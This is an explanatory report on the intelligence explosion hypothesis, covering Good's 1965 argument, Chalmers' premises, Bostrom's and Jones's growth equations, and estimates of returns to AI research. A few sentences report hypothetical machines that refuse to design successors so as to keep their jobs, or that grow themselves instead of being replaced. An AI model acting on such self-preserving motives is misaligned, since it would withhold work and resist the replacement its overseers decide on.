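# Intelligence explosion: whether machines that design better machines could set off runaway AI progress

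## What an intelligence explosion is

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI systems themselves, that would fit years of advances into months or less. Designing AI systems is intellectual work, so machines that became good at it could help make better machines, which would be even better designers, creating a feedback loop. The definition follows *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies. They consider the evidence that an intelligence explosion could happen preliminary but serious enough to prepare for.

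### Good's statement and its company

The name comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who presented the argument in talks in 1962 and 1963 and published it in 1965. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", and that human intelligence would fall far behind. He argued that machines would design all the later ones, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Later writers often omit this condition when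 they quote him.

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. He expected it to be a very large artificial neural network that would learn partly by reinforcement (reward and punishment), and the leading AI systems of 2026 fit that description.

In 1959 Good had already predicted an "explosion" once a good enough machine began designing a better one, in a passage quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writing on the subject (Muehlhauser, 2012). Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described how this might happen. People would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, for many times the money, one with that of a human baby, and for a little more, one with that of a baby Newton. They would then educate this last machine, teach it how it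 works, and ask it for a larger and more economical design. A footnote defined "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He accepted that a ceiling on machine intelligence might prevent it, though he would have bet against one.

Others had similar ideas. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for BBC radio, Turing (1951) expected that once machines began to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted by Muehlhauser). In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir of the mathematician and computing pioneer, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about technological progress that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky wrote in September 1966 that programs with a genuine capacity to improve themselves would set off "a rapid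 evolutionary process", in a passage Scientific American reprinted as *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*. Later literature usually starts from Good's version.

### How developers make an AI model today

Good pictured a machine at a drawing board. The present process is messier, and the shape of the loop depends on its details.

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable numerical settings. An automatic procedure called training finds those settings. Engineers decide what the network should look like, what data it should learn from and how the training should proceed. So a new model begins with research ideas, such as a different internal layout, a cleaner mixture of data or a more efficient way to do the arithmetic.

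Most ideas fail, and testing each one at full size would cost too much, so researchers try them in small experiments. They train one small network with the change and one without it, then use the difference to estimate the effect at full size. The estimate can be wrong because some changes that help a small model do little for a large one, and vice versa.

The long training run comes next. The network predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and the training program adjusts the network's settings so that the prediction would have been slightly better. This process repeats over an enormous body of data, on many thousands of chips working together. Chan and colleagues note that such runs can take three months or more.

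The resulting model knows a great deal but is not yet much use as a worker. Further training, called post-training, teaches it to follow instructions and complete tasks. For mathematics and programming, much of this training now works by trial and error. The model attempts a problem repeatedly, a checker identifies the successful attempts, and the training strengthens whatever led to them.

Finally, the developer puts the model to work. Ordinary code around the model, called a scaffold, gives it tools, memory and instructions so that it can act as an agent, which writes programs, runs them, reads the results and decides what to try next. Some of these agents work on experiments for the next model inside the company that made them, creating a feedback loop in which models help build their successors.

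All of these stages use computing power, or compute, for different purposes. *Training compute* makes a model. *Experimental compute* tests ideas. *Inference compute* runs finished models, either for customers or for the developer's own research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a study by economists and AI researchers, cites an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the other 90% went to experiments, meaning training that did not directly shape a released product. Even a laboratory with unlimited good ideas would still have to wait for chips to test them.

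Inference compute limits how many AI systems could do research at once, and Chan and colleagues use it to estimate that number. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, which can stand for one researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten either way. The leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as human experts at this work would need no more compute to run than today's systems, and it doesn't show how much faster research would go.

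Developers also get more out of the chips they have. This is measured by *algorithmic efficiency*, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method halves the compute needed, algorithmic efficiency doubles. Cunningham and colleagues offer a simple measure, the compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. By 2026 that had fallen by a factor of 700, or roughly 2.5 per year. A related kind of improvement reduces the compute needed to run finished models, so the same chips can run more copies.

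Better algorithms can partly substitute for extra chips, so much of the recent debate concerns a *software intelligence explosion*, driven by better algorithms, data and code on a fixed stock of chips. AI can also help design chips, but a new chip factory takes years to build, while a developer can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately.

### Four things that people confuse

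"Recursive self-improvement" is the usual name for the loop, but definitions vary. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 post, applies the term to an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) uses a stricter definition, under which the system must also get better at improving itself, with no diminishing returns. A looser definition, in which AI systems help make better AI systems that then contribute more, is more useful because it leaves open whether progress accelerates, holds steady or peters out.

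In that loose sense the loop already exists, because AI helps with AI research. According to Anthropic's own figures, reported by Chan and colleagues, AI systems did 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision. Engineers have also long relied on better computer chips to run the software they use to design the next ones, and nobody expects this to cause runaway progress in chip design.

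Full automation would be a further step, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the point when AI can, on its own, make technical improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost. Companies might reach that point and still employ people, because of regulation or because they are slow to change. But even a company that dismissed every human researcher could see no acceleration. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, and the difficulty grows faster than the AI workforce does, progress slows down even with machines doing all of the work. Cunningham and colleagues point out that Good overlooked this possibility when he wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

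*Self-sustaining acceleration* is AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. AI has advanced quickly for years, but companies have achieved this by increasing those inputs. Estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues suggest that staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the supply of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. To test for self-sustaining acceleration, one would have to hold both fixed and measure how long each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes. If successive doublings took twelve months, then nine, then seven, progress would be accelerating without added inputs. If each took twelve months, progress would be exponential, which is fast but is not acceleration in this sense. If they took twelve months, then fifteen, then nineteen, progress would be slowing.

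Progress could also accelerate before AI research is fully automated. In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, acceleration depends on how strongly a gain in capability raises the rate of further gains, and that effect could pass the threshold while people still did part of the research. If the remaining human work then became the bottleneck, the acceleration would stop again.

To count as an intelligence explosion, the loop must also be large and fast enough to compress years of advances into months. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took 1% less time than the one before, the acceleration would sustain itself, but progress would take fifty years to reach twice its original pace.

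Some economists use the term "intelligence explosion" more strictly. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for the case in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time, which is a common property of simple growth equations. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Nobody expects actual capabilities to become infinite. Some problems can't be solved until others have been, and hardware can run only so fast, so the equation must fail before then.

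Growth can meet the strict definition without meeting the ordinary one, and vice versa. The dull example above reaches infinity on paper, but only after a hundred years. A burst that ran at ten times the normal pace for one year and then hit a physical limit would never reach infinity, but it would deliver a decade of progress in twelve months. The burst is the case that should worry a government or a laboratory. The rest of this report therefore uses "intelligence explosion" in Chan and colleagues' sense, which is also closer to Good's footnote of 1962, and uses *singular growth* for growth that would reach infinity at a finite date if the model held for ever.

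### Editing oneself and building a successor

"Self-improvement" suggests a machine that rewrites its own code, an old idea known as seed AI. An agent working on an AI company's next model mostly runs experiments on other networks instead, and the result is a new model with its own settings. Yampolskiy pointed out that if most of the code changes from one generation to the next, it is unclear what the "self" is. He suggested that it may be better to think of a system that creates a different system to pursue the same goals.

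The two routes differ mainly in how long they take. Training a successor may take several months. An agent can rewrite parts of its own scaffold much faster, and developers can train an existing model further without starting again, but it is uncertain how much either method can improve a system.

Good's argument covers both. He had read a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. Good replied that this would be no great obstacle, because the machine could gradually improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. He had made the same suggestion in 1962 about a selfish machine, which people might allow to grow larger instead of replacing itself. He also wrote then that if several machines communicated closely enough, it would be a matter of definition whether they were one machine or many. The thousands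 of agents in a present-day laboratory, all running the same model and passing work to one another, are a fair example.

So the argument depends on how strong the loop is, not on any particular picture of the machine. The first question is whether each improvement brings the next one sooner, even when good ideas get harder to find, chips are scarce and training runs take months. The second is whether such a process could start in a single program, inside one company, or only across a whole industry with its chip factories and power stations. The third is what would happen to the effort to keep new machine designers safe if they followed one another faster than people could examine them, and whether that effort should begin before anyone knows if the loop is strong enough.

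## Good's argument, premise by premise

Good stated his argument in a few sentences, which leave several assumptions unspoken. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt it as a chain of three premises:

1. People will build machines at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon afterwards, there will be machines more intelligent than any human.
3. Soon after that, there will be machines far more intelligent than any human.

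Chalmers used "far more" to mean a gap at least as wide as the one between the most intelligent human and a mouse. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He also qualified every premise with "absent defeaters", where defeaters are events such as a war or a ban that would stop people or machines from using the abilities they have.

### Matching people, then exceeding them

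Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. The brain is a biological machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Some philosophers disagree. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. John Searle argued that even a faithful simulation of a brain might have no mind. Chalmers set Searle's objection aside by judging intelligence on behaviour alone, since a machine that merely acted superintelligent would change the world just as much.

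In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. That caution looks dated now that AI systems do about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, by the company's own estimate. Chalmers also noted that a system well below human level overall could start the loop, provided it could design better systems.

The second premise depends on how people build the first such machine. Chalmers called a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because improving the process does not make the children more intelligent. Simulating a brain may not be extendible either, since a more accurate simulation would not be more intelligent than the original brain. Machine learning, the route developers have taken, looks much more promising, because they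 can improve the learning procedure or run it for longer.

One objection is that the method might stop producing gains at about the human level. Chalmers thought it would be a surprising coincidence if evolution had just reached the highest possible level of intelligence, but a method can have its own limits. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a program can check the answer, and that performance may level off where no such check exists.

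### The size of successive gains

The third premise contains Good's reasoning. If people designed the first machine that is better at designing than they are, that machine can design something better than itself. Its successor can do the same, and so on.

This gives a sequence that keeps rising, but it might not rise far. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability, and every machine designs a successor 10% better than itself. The scores run 100, 110, 121, 133, 146, and so on. They pass 200 at the eighth successor and 10,000 at the forty-ninth, and they pass any number given enough generations.

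Now suppose that each gain is half the one before: 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. The scores run 100, 110, 115, 117.5, 118.75. After the first gain the total is 10 points short of 20, and the second gain covers half of that distance. The third covers half of what is left, and so does every later one, so the gains never total more than 20. However many machines follow, none will score above 120. (If the gains are percentages that compound, the limit is slightly higher, at about 121.)

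Every machine in this second sequence is better than its designer, as Good said it would be, but there is no explosion. To conclude that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, Good needs another premise about how large each gain is compared with the one before.

Chalmers supplied the *proportionality thesis*, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If so, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can design one 10% more intelligent than itself, and intelligence grows without limit as this repeats. At 10% a generation, the thesis only has to hold for 49 generations to produce a hundredfold gain.

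Ord notes that gains can also shrink and still add up without limit, if they shrink slowly enough. For example, if each gain is 10 points divided by the number of the generation (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), the total eventually passes any given number. But the first 100 points take more than 12,000 generations, which is too slow to call an explosion.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrated the issue with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. While *k* stayed below 1, the neutron count rose a little and levelled off. Once Fermi had raised it to 1.0006, the count doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down. Yudkowsky described three possible futures for AI in the same terms: a "fizzle"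 if the return on each improvement is well below 1, a "combustion" if it is slightly above, and an explosion if it is far above. He acknowledged that nobody understands intelligence well enough to calculate this return in advance, as Fermi could calculate *k* because he understood uranium.

Chalmers offered little evidence for the proportionality thesis. His main example was Alan Turing. He suggested that Turing was only relatively slightly better at design than an average person, but that this made the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance". The philosopher David Thorstad raised two objections in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). First, a single case from the birth of computing, when all the easy discoveries had yet to be made, cannot show that gains stay large over a long line of machines. Second, many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent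 than he was but much worse at designing computers, so the example concerns design talent rather than intelligence.

Both objections are sound, though Chalmers had an answer to the second. His argument works for any ability that helps a system create other systems with more of it, and programming is plausibly one. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none had focused on the proportionality thesis.

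### Obstacles and defeaters

Chalmers also listed ways the explosion might fail to happen. Some are *structural obstacles*, which would prevent any ability from amplifying itself very far. Human intelligence might lie near an upper limit, people might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or gains might dwindle as in the halving sequence. He considered dwindling gains the most serious of these, but thought a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still have some of the effects of an explosion.

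*Correlation obstacles* would arise if an explosion in one ability did little to improve others. Machines might become far better at programming without becoming much better at science or at making peace.

The defeaters come under *manifestation obstacles*, where machines with better successors are possible but nobody creates them. Some are situational, such as a disaster or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motivational. People might lose interest or forbid the work, and machines might decide that creating successors is not in their interest, as one does in Good's science fiction story. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely to prevent an explosion, though he was far from sure there would be any. When he raised the subject at West Point, the US military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the American government would probably not block such research,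 because a foreign power might then build the machines first.

The qualification matters to anyone who reads the argument as a forecast. Chalmers observed that most feedback loops in nature run out of some resource, and he counted that as a defeater. So all three of his premises could be true without an intelligence explosion ever happening.

### Bostrom's formula

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the question into one about rates:

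rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed for one more unit of intelligence.

The formula separates two effects that the proportionality thesis combines. A more intelligent machine puts more effective effort into its successor, but the successor may also be harder to improve. The formula also counts people's work, alongside the machine's, as part of optimisation power.

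Suppose that effort grows in step with intelligence, so that a machine ten times as intelligent contributes ten times the effort. If recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence then rises by ten times as many units a year, which is ordinary exponential growth. If recalcitrance falls to a tenth of its earlier level, intelligence rises by a hundred times as many units a year, and in the equation it reaches infinity at a finite date. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, worked out the case where recalcitrance rises instead. If it grows tenfold along with effort, the two cancel out, and intelligence increases by roughly the same amount every year.

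The formula leaves open which of these is true. Benthall pointed out that Bostrom gave no units for intelligence, effort or recalcitrance. Without units, nobody can measure recalcitrance and then predict growth from it.

Bostrom gave several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Developers could train a system on far more data or run it on better hardware, and one clever insight might be enough to produce superintelligence. Thorstad replied that the first two are plausible but give no reason to expect rapid gains to continue for long, and that the third restates the hope without supporting it.

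In Bostrom's most explosive model, recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence. Thorstad reports that intelligence in this model doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Bostrom supported the model with Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He asked readers to suppose that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months while the effort of improving it stays roughly constant. Each doubling then adds twice as much capacity as the last for the same effort, so recalcitrance must be falling.

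Thorstad objected that the effort was not constant. He concluded that recalcitrance had been rising because, by a leading economic estimate, the research needed for each doubling of chip capacity grew eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Recalcitrance did rise if it is measured as effort per doubling, but Bostrom's formula uses effort per unit. A doubling at the end of that period added over a million times as many transistors as one at the start, so the effort per transistor fell steeply. Thorstad's stronger objection is that computers did not become twice as intelligent each time their number of transistors doubled.

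Benthall tried to estimate recalcitrance from first principles, at least for prediction, which he considered an essential part of intelligence. A system can improve its predictions by calculating more accurately, until its calculations are perfect, or by calculating faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It can improve its starting assumptions only by learning from data, and it must interact with the outside world to get new data. Benthall concluded that a system could not achieve an explosion by changing its algorithms alone. But these are limits on an ideal reasoner, and they do not show how far real systems are from reaching them.

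### Faster thinking and better thinking

*Can Intelligence Explode?*, a 2012 paper by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which machines think the same thoughts in less and less time.

If a computer running a society of simulated people became a thousand times faster, the effect would depend on what sped up. If the people and their surroundings sped up together, the people would notice nothing. They would make discoveries sooner as seen from outside, but none of them would have become more intelligent. If only the people sped up, they could think longer about each observation, and their decisions should improve, though perhaps only up to a point, because anyone can work out only so much from little information. Hutter saw the same puzzle in ordinary software. If two programs always give the same answers and one is faster,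 the faster one is not obviously more intelligent.

Better thinking may also have a ceiling. Nobody can improve on perfect play at noughts and crosses, however fast their computer. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but finding it would take too much calculation, so machines can only get closer to it. Hutter measured general intelligence on a scale from 0 to 1, which averages a system's performance over every kind of environment it might face. A theoretical agent called AIXI is at the top, but no computer could fully run it. Growth on this scale must eventually flatten out. Hutter doubted that people are already near the top, but he couldn't rule it out.

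If an intelligence explosion means years of advances in months, faster thinking could be enough to cause one. Researchers who thought ten times as fast would get through a decade of thinking in a year, although their experiments would still have to wait for chips. Hutter, however, considered an explosion on fixed computing power implausible, even with better algorithms. The 700-fold reduction in the compute needed to match GPT-2 shows that there was plenty of room for improvement, but developers achieved it while their supply of chips was growing, so it doesn't show whether they could do the same with a fixed supply.

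### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

Thorstad granted that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may approach the human level. He attacked the claim that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. He argued that rapid growth often stops, and one of his examples is the world's population. A 1960 model fitted to its accelerating growth predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026, but the United Nations projections he cites level off at about 11 billion.

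The first of his five reasons for doubt is that sustained growth of this kind would be extraordinary, so the claim needs extraordinary evidence. Defenders can answer that growth has sped up dramatically before. Hutter quotes estimates by the economist Robin Hanson that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it and every 15 years in the industrial era. This makes another acceleration less far-fetched, though two past jumps are weak evidence about AI in particular. *Rebooting the singularity*, an academic defence of the hypothesis, instead separates a weak version from a strong one and argues that the weak version has much better support and is nearly as worrying.

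The second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easiest fish first. In the United States, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Machines will face the same difficulty because it comes from the problems themselves.

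Many models of an intelligence explosion already include this effect, as Thorstad acknowledges. If each improvement takes 20% more work than the last but makes the AI workforce 30% more productive, improvements still come faster and faster. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), ideas get harder to find, but an explosion still follows if the returns to research exceed a threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that the returns in software may be high enough, but that the evidence is not conclusive.

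Bottlenecks are the third reason. If a process has ten equal parts and nine become almost instantaneous, the whole can run at most ten times as fast, because the tenth part still takes as long as before. But a tenfold speed-up of AI research would be enough for an intelligence explosion. The most obvious bottleneck for a software intelligence explosion is compute. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), how much it limits progress depends largely on how well extra research labour can substitute for it.

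Fourth, growth runs into physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more tightly makes them overheat, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Defenders generally accept that there are limits but disagree about where they are. Ord thinks growth could plateau many orders of magnitude above its starting point, but he also lists limits it might reach much sooner, such as the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, or gaps in the training data.

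These four reasons weigh heavily against the claim Thorstad set out to refute, that machines will end up as far above people as people are above mice. They weigh much less against a short burst of very fast progress.

His fifth reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources used to produce it. He cites a study of chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best chips grew 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If he is right, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing resources to grow faster than exponentially. But whether the gains count as linear depends on the scale used to measure performance.

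### How the measure changes the verdict

Ord uses chess to show why. Players have Elo ratings, and the gap between two ratings gives the odds that one player will beat the other. Every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Suppose that a chess program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 100 points a year. Ignoring draws, its progress looks like this:

| Year | Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
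|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 3 | 300 | 5.6 to 1 | 85% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

The program's progress is linear when measured in Elo points, exponential when measured in odds of winning, and slowing when measured in probability of winning. Ord finds it unclear whether Elo points or odds are the better measure, so the chess gains that Thorstad describes as linear could equally be described as exponential. If each doubling of compute added 120 Elo points, playing strength measured in odds would also double each time.

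Chalmers had conceded that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. Rescaling can also make progress towards a ceiling look like an explosion. In the halving sequence, the machines are 20 points below their ceiling at first, then 10, 5 and 2.5. Hutter discussed a scale for chess programs that divides 1 by the distance from perfect play. A similar scale here, dividing 20 by the distance from the ceiling, would give the same machines scores of 1, 2, 4 and 8, which double for ever. Hutter thought such a result would probably be a mathematical curiosity with no real explosion behind it.

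Sometimes, though, the rescaled measure is the one that matters. Ord's example is the reliability of a system that gets 90% of its tasks right, then 95%, then 97.5%. Its accuracy improves by smaller and smaller amounts, but it goes from one mistake in ten tasks to one in forty, and anyone who wants to leave it working unattended will care more about that.

Ord shows that if two measures always grow without limit together, as Elo points and odds do, growth that is singular on one is also singular on the other. Whether growth is faster than exponential is the more practical question, and the answer can still depend on the measure.

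Researchers can study the loop without measuring intelligence by asking how much research it takes to double algorithmic efficiency, and how much more research the improved systems can then do. Efficiency has a natural unit, compute, which intelligence lacks. Ord warns that this describes an explosion in AI labour, not intelligence, because AI systems could become extremely cheap to run but remain poor at work that no program can check. Cheaper AI researchers would still speed up the search for better ones, though, and developers can measure their effect on the pace of research.

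## Whether each improvement speeds up the next

Progress speeds up only if the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a toy example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write eighteen, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

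If the second doubling instead takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half, they last 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. Progress speeds up, and in theory infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. Progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before, and slows down if it takes more than twice as many.

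### Jones's equation

Economists have a standard equation for this kind of problem. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity in a whole economy, and most models of an intelligence explosion now start from it:

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, which for AI usually means algorithmic efficiency. *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant that sets the overall pace. λ (lambda) and β (beta) determine how the system behaves.

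λ stands for duplication. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. In practice some of them try the same ideas or get in each other's way, so economists usually take λ to be less than 1. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 2^0.6, or about 1.5.

β stands for ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is easier to see in the percentage growth rate, which comes from dividing both sides of the equation by *A*:

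growth rate = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

With β = 0.4 and a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of efficiency divides the growth rate by 2^0.4, or about 1.32, so each doubling takes about 32% longer than the one before. Any β above zero slows a fixed team in this way, and the usual remedy is to keep adding researchers.

How many more does it take? For the growth rate to stay constant, L^λ has to grow as fast as A^β. This happens when efficiency doubles λ/β times for each doubling of research labour. The ratio λ/β is the *returns to research*, or *r*. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, *r* is 1.5, so a company that doubles its research effort gets one and a half doublings of efficiency, or a 2.8-fold gain. (Definitions of *r* often refer to cumulative effort instead. When effort grows at a steady rate, the cumulative total grows at the same rate, so the ratio comes out the same.)

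### Closing the loop

So far the researchers have come from outside the equation. Now let AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of compute, *C*. If efficiency doubles, each chip does twice as much research, so the total amount of research labour is *C* × *A*. Putting this in place of *L* gives:

rate of improvement = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by *A* again gives the growth rate:

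growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Only *A* can change on the right-hand side. If λ is larger than β, meaning *r* is above 1, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as efficiency rises. If λ equals β, the exponent is zero and growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls as efficiency rises.

Each doubling of efficiency now doubles research effort, which produces *r* further doublings of efficiency. If *r* is above 1, each doubling leads to more than one further doubling.

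Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next one takes 1 ÷ 2^(λ−β) times as long. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, that is about 0.87. Swapping the two values gives 1.15. If the first doubling takes six months, the later ones take this many months:

| Doubling | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 (r = 1.5) | λ = 0.5, β = 0.5 (r = 1) | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 (r = 0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
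| 2nd | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| 3rd | 4.5 | 6.0 | 7.9 |
| 4th | 4.0 | 6.0 | 9.1 |
| 5th | 3.4 | 6.0 | 10.4 |
| 10th | 1.7 | 6.0 | 20.9 |
| First ten together | 35 | 60 | 121 |

With *r* at 1.5, ten doublings of efficiency, roughly a thousandfold increase, take about three years. Growth is singular in this case, because the infinitely many doublings that follow would take only another 12 months, for a total of about 46 months. With *r* at 0.67, the same ten doublings take ten years, and progress keeps slowing.

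Growth can still be fast while it is slowing, though. Full automation could suddenly increase research effort, and Forethought guesses that this alone could cut the doubling time for efficiency from about six months to one or two. If the first doubling took a month and *r* were only 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency would still rise about thirtyfold in a little under a year before progress became much slower. If *r* were 3, those four doublings would take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

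Ord uses *r* for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, rather than for the returns to research, λ/β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, his *r* is 1.2, while the returns to research are 1.5. Progress accelerates when both numbers are above 1, which happens in exactly the same cases, but they can't be swapped in a calculation. The difference λ − β determines how sharply progress accelerates. If λ were 0.06 and β were 0.04, the returns to research would still be 1.5, but each doubling would take almost 99% as long as the one before.

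### Estimates from other fields

If progress has been steady, researchers can estimate the ratio without waiting for AI to do the research, by dividing the technology's growth rate by the growth rate of the research effort behind it.

The best-known evidence on falling research productivity comes from older industries. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) splits growth into the number of researchers and the productivity of each one. Across the industries, products and firms it covers, the number of researchers rose substantially while their productivity fell sharply. The eighteenfold rise in chip research that Thorstad cited against Bostrom comes from this paper.

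That result does not rule out an intelligence explosion. An eighteenfold rise is just over four doublings of effort. Over the same 43 years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times, at the usual Moore's law pace of one doubling every two years. So each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of capacity, which puts *r* at about 5. Forethought gives similar figures, about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for the chips used in AI, but suspects they are somewhat too high.

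Despite these returns, chips did not set off an explosion, because people still had to design them, and a chip that is twice as good does not do the work of twice as many engineers.

Returns in the economy as a whole look much lower. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses Jones's equation with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, which makes *r* about 0.3. Even so, in its calculation a rapidly growing AI research workforce raises productivity about 50-fold in a decade, equal to more than 300 years of progress at the usual pace. The workforce grows at a rate fixed in advance, so its growth doesn't depend on the productivity gains. Low returns rule out self-sustaining acceleration, but progress can still be rapid for as long as something else keeps adding researchers.

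### Estimates for AI software

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, surveyed the methods for estimating such returns and applied them to software. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls this the most detailed study of the subject to date. Forethought lists central estimates of *r* from this line of research:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
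| Programs that solve logic puzzles (SAT solvers) | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, by data needed | 1.6 |
| Computer vision, by training compute needed | 1.4 |
| Linear programming, used in planning and scheduling | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

Forethought considers the estimate for computer vision the most relevant to advanced AI. Between 2012 and 2022, the training efficiency of image-recognition systems doubled about every nine months. The number of researchers grew more slowly, so the estimate of *r* is above 1, but its 90% range is wide, from 0.8 to 2.4.

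Forethought then adjusted these numbers by judgement. Training efficiency leaves out better post-training and methods that make a finished model run faster. Including them might raise *r* by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities might double it again, so Forethought's best guess was roughly 1 to 4. It then cut the range to about 0.5 to 2 because holding hardware fixed could make discoveries harder. The threshold lies inside that range, and the adjustments are as large as the gap being measured.

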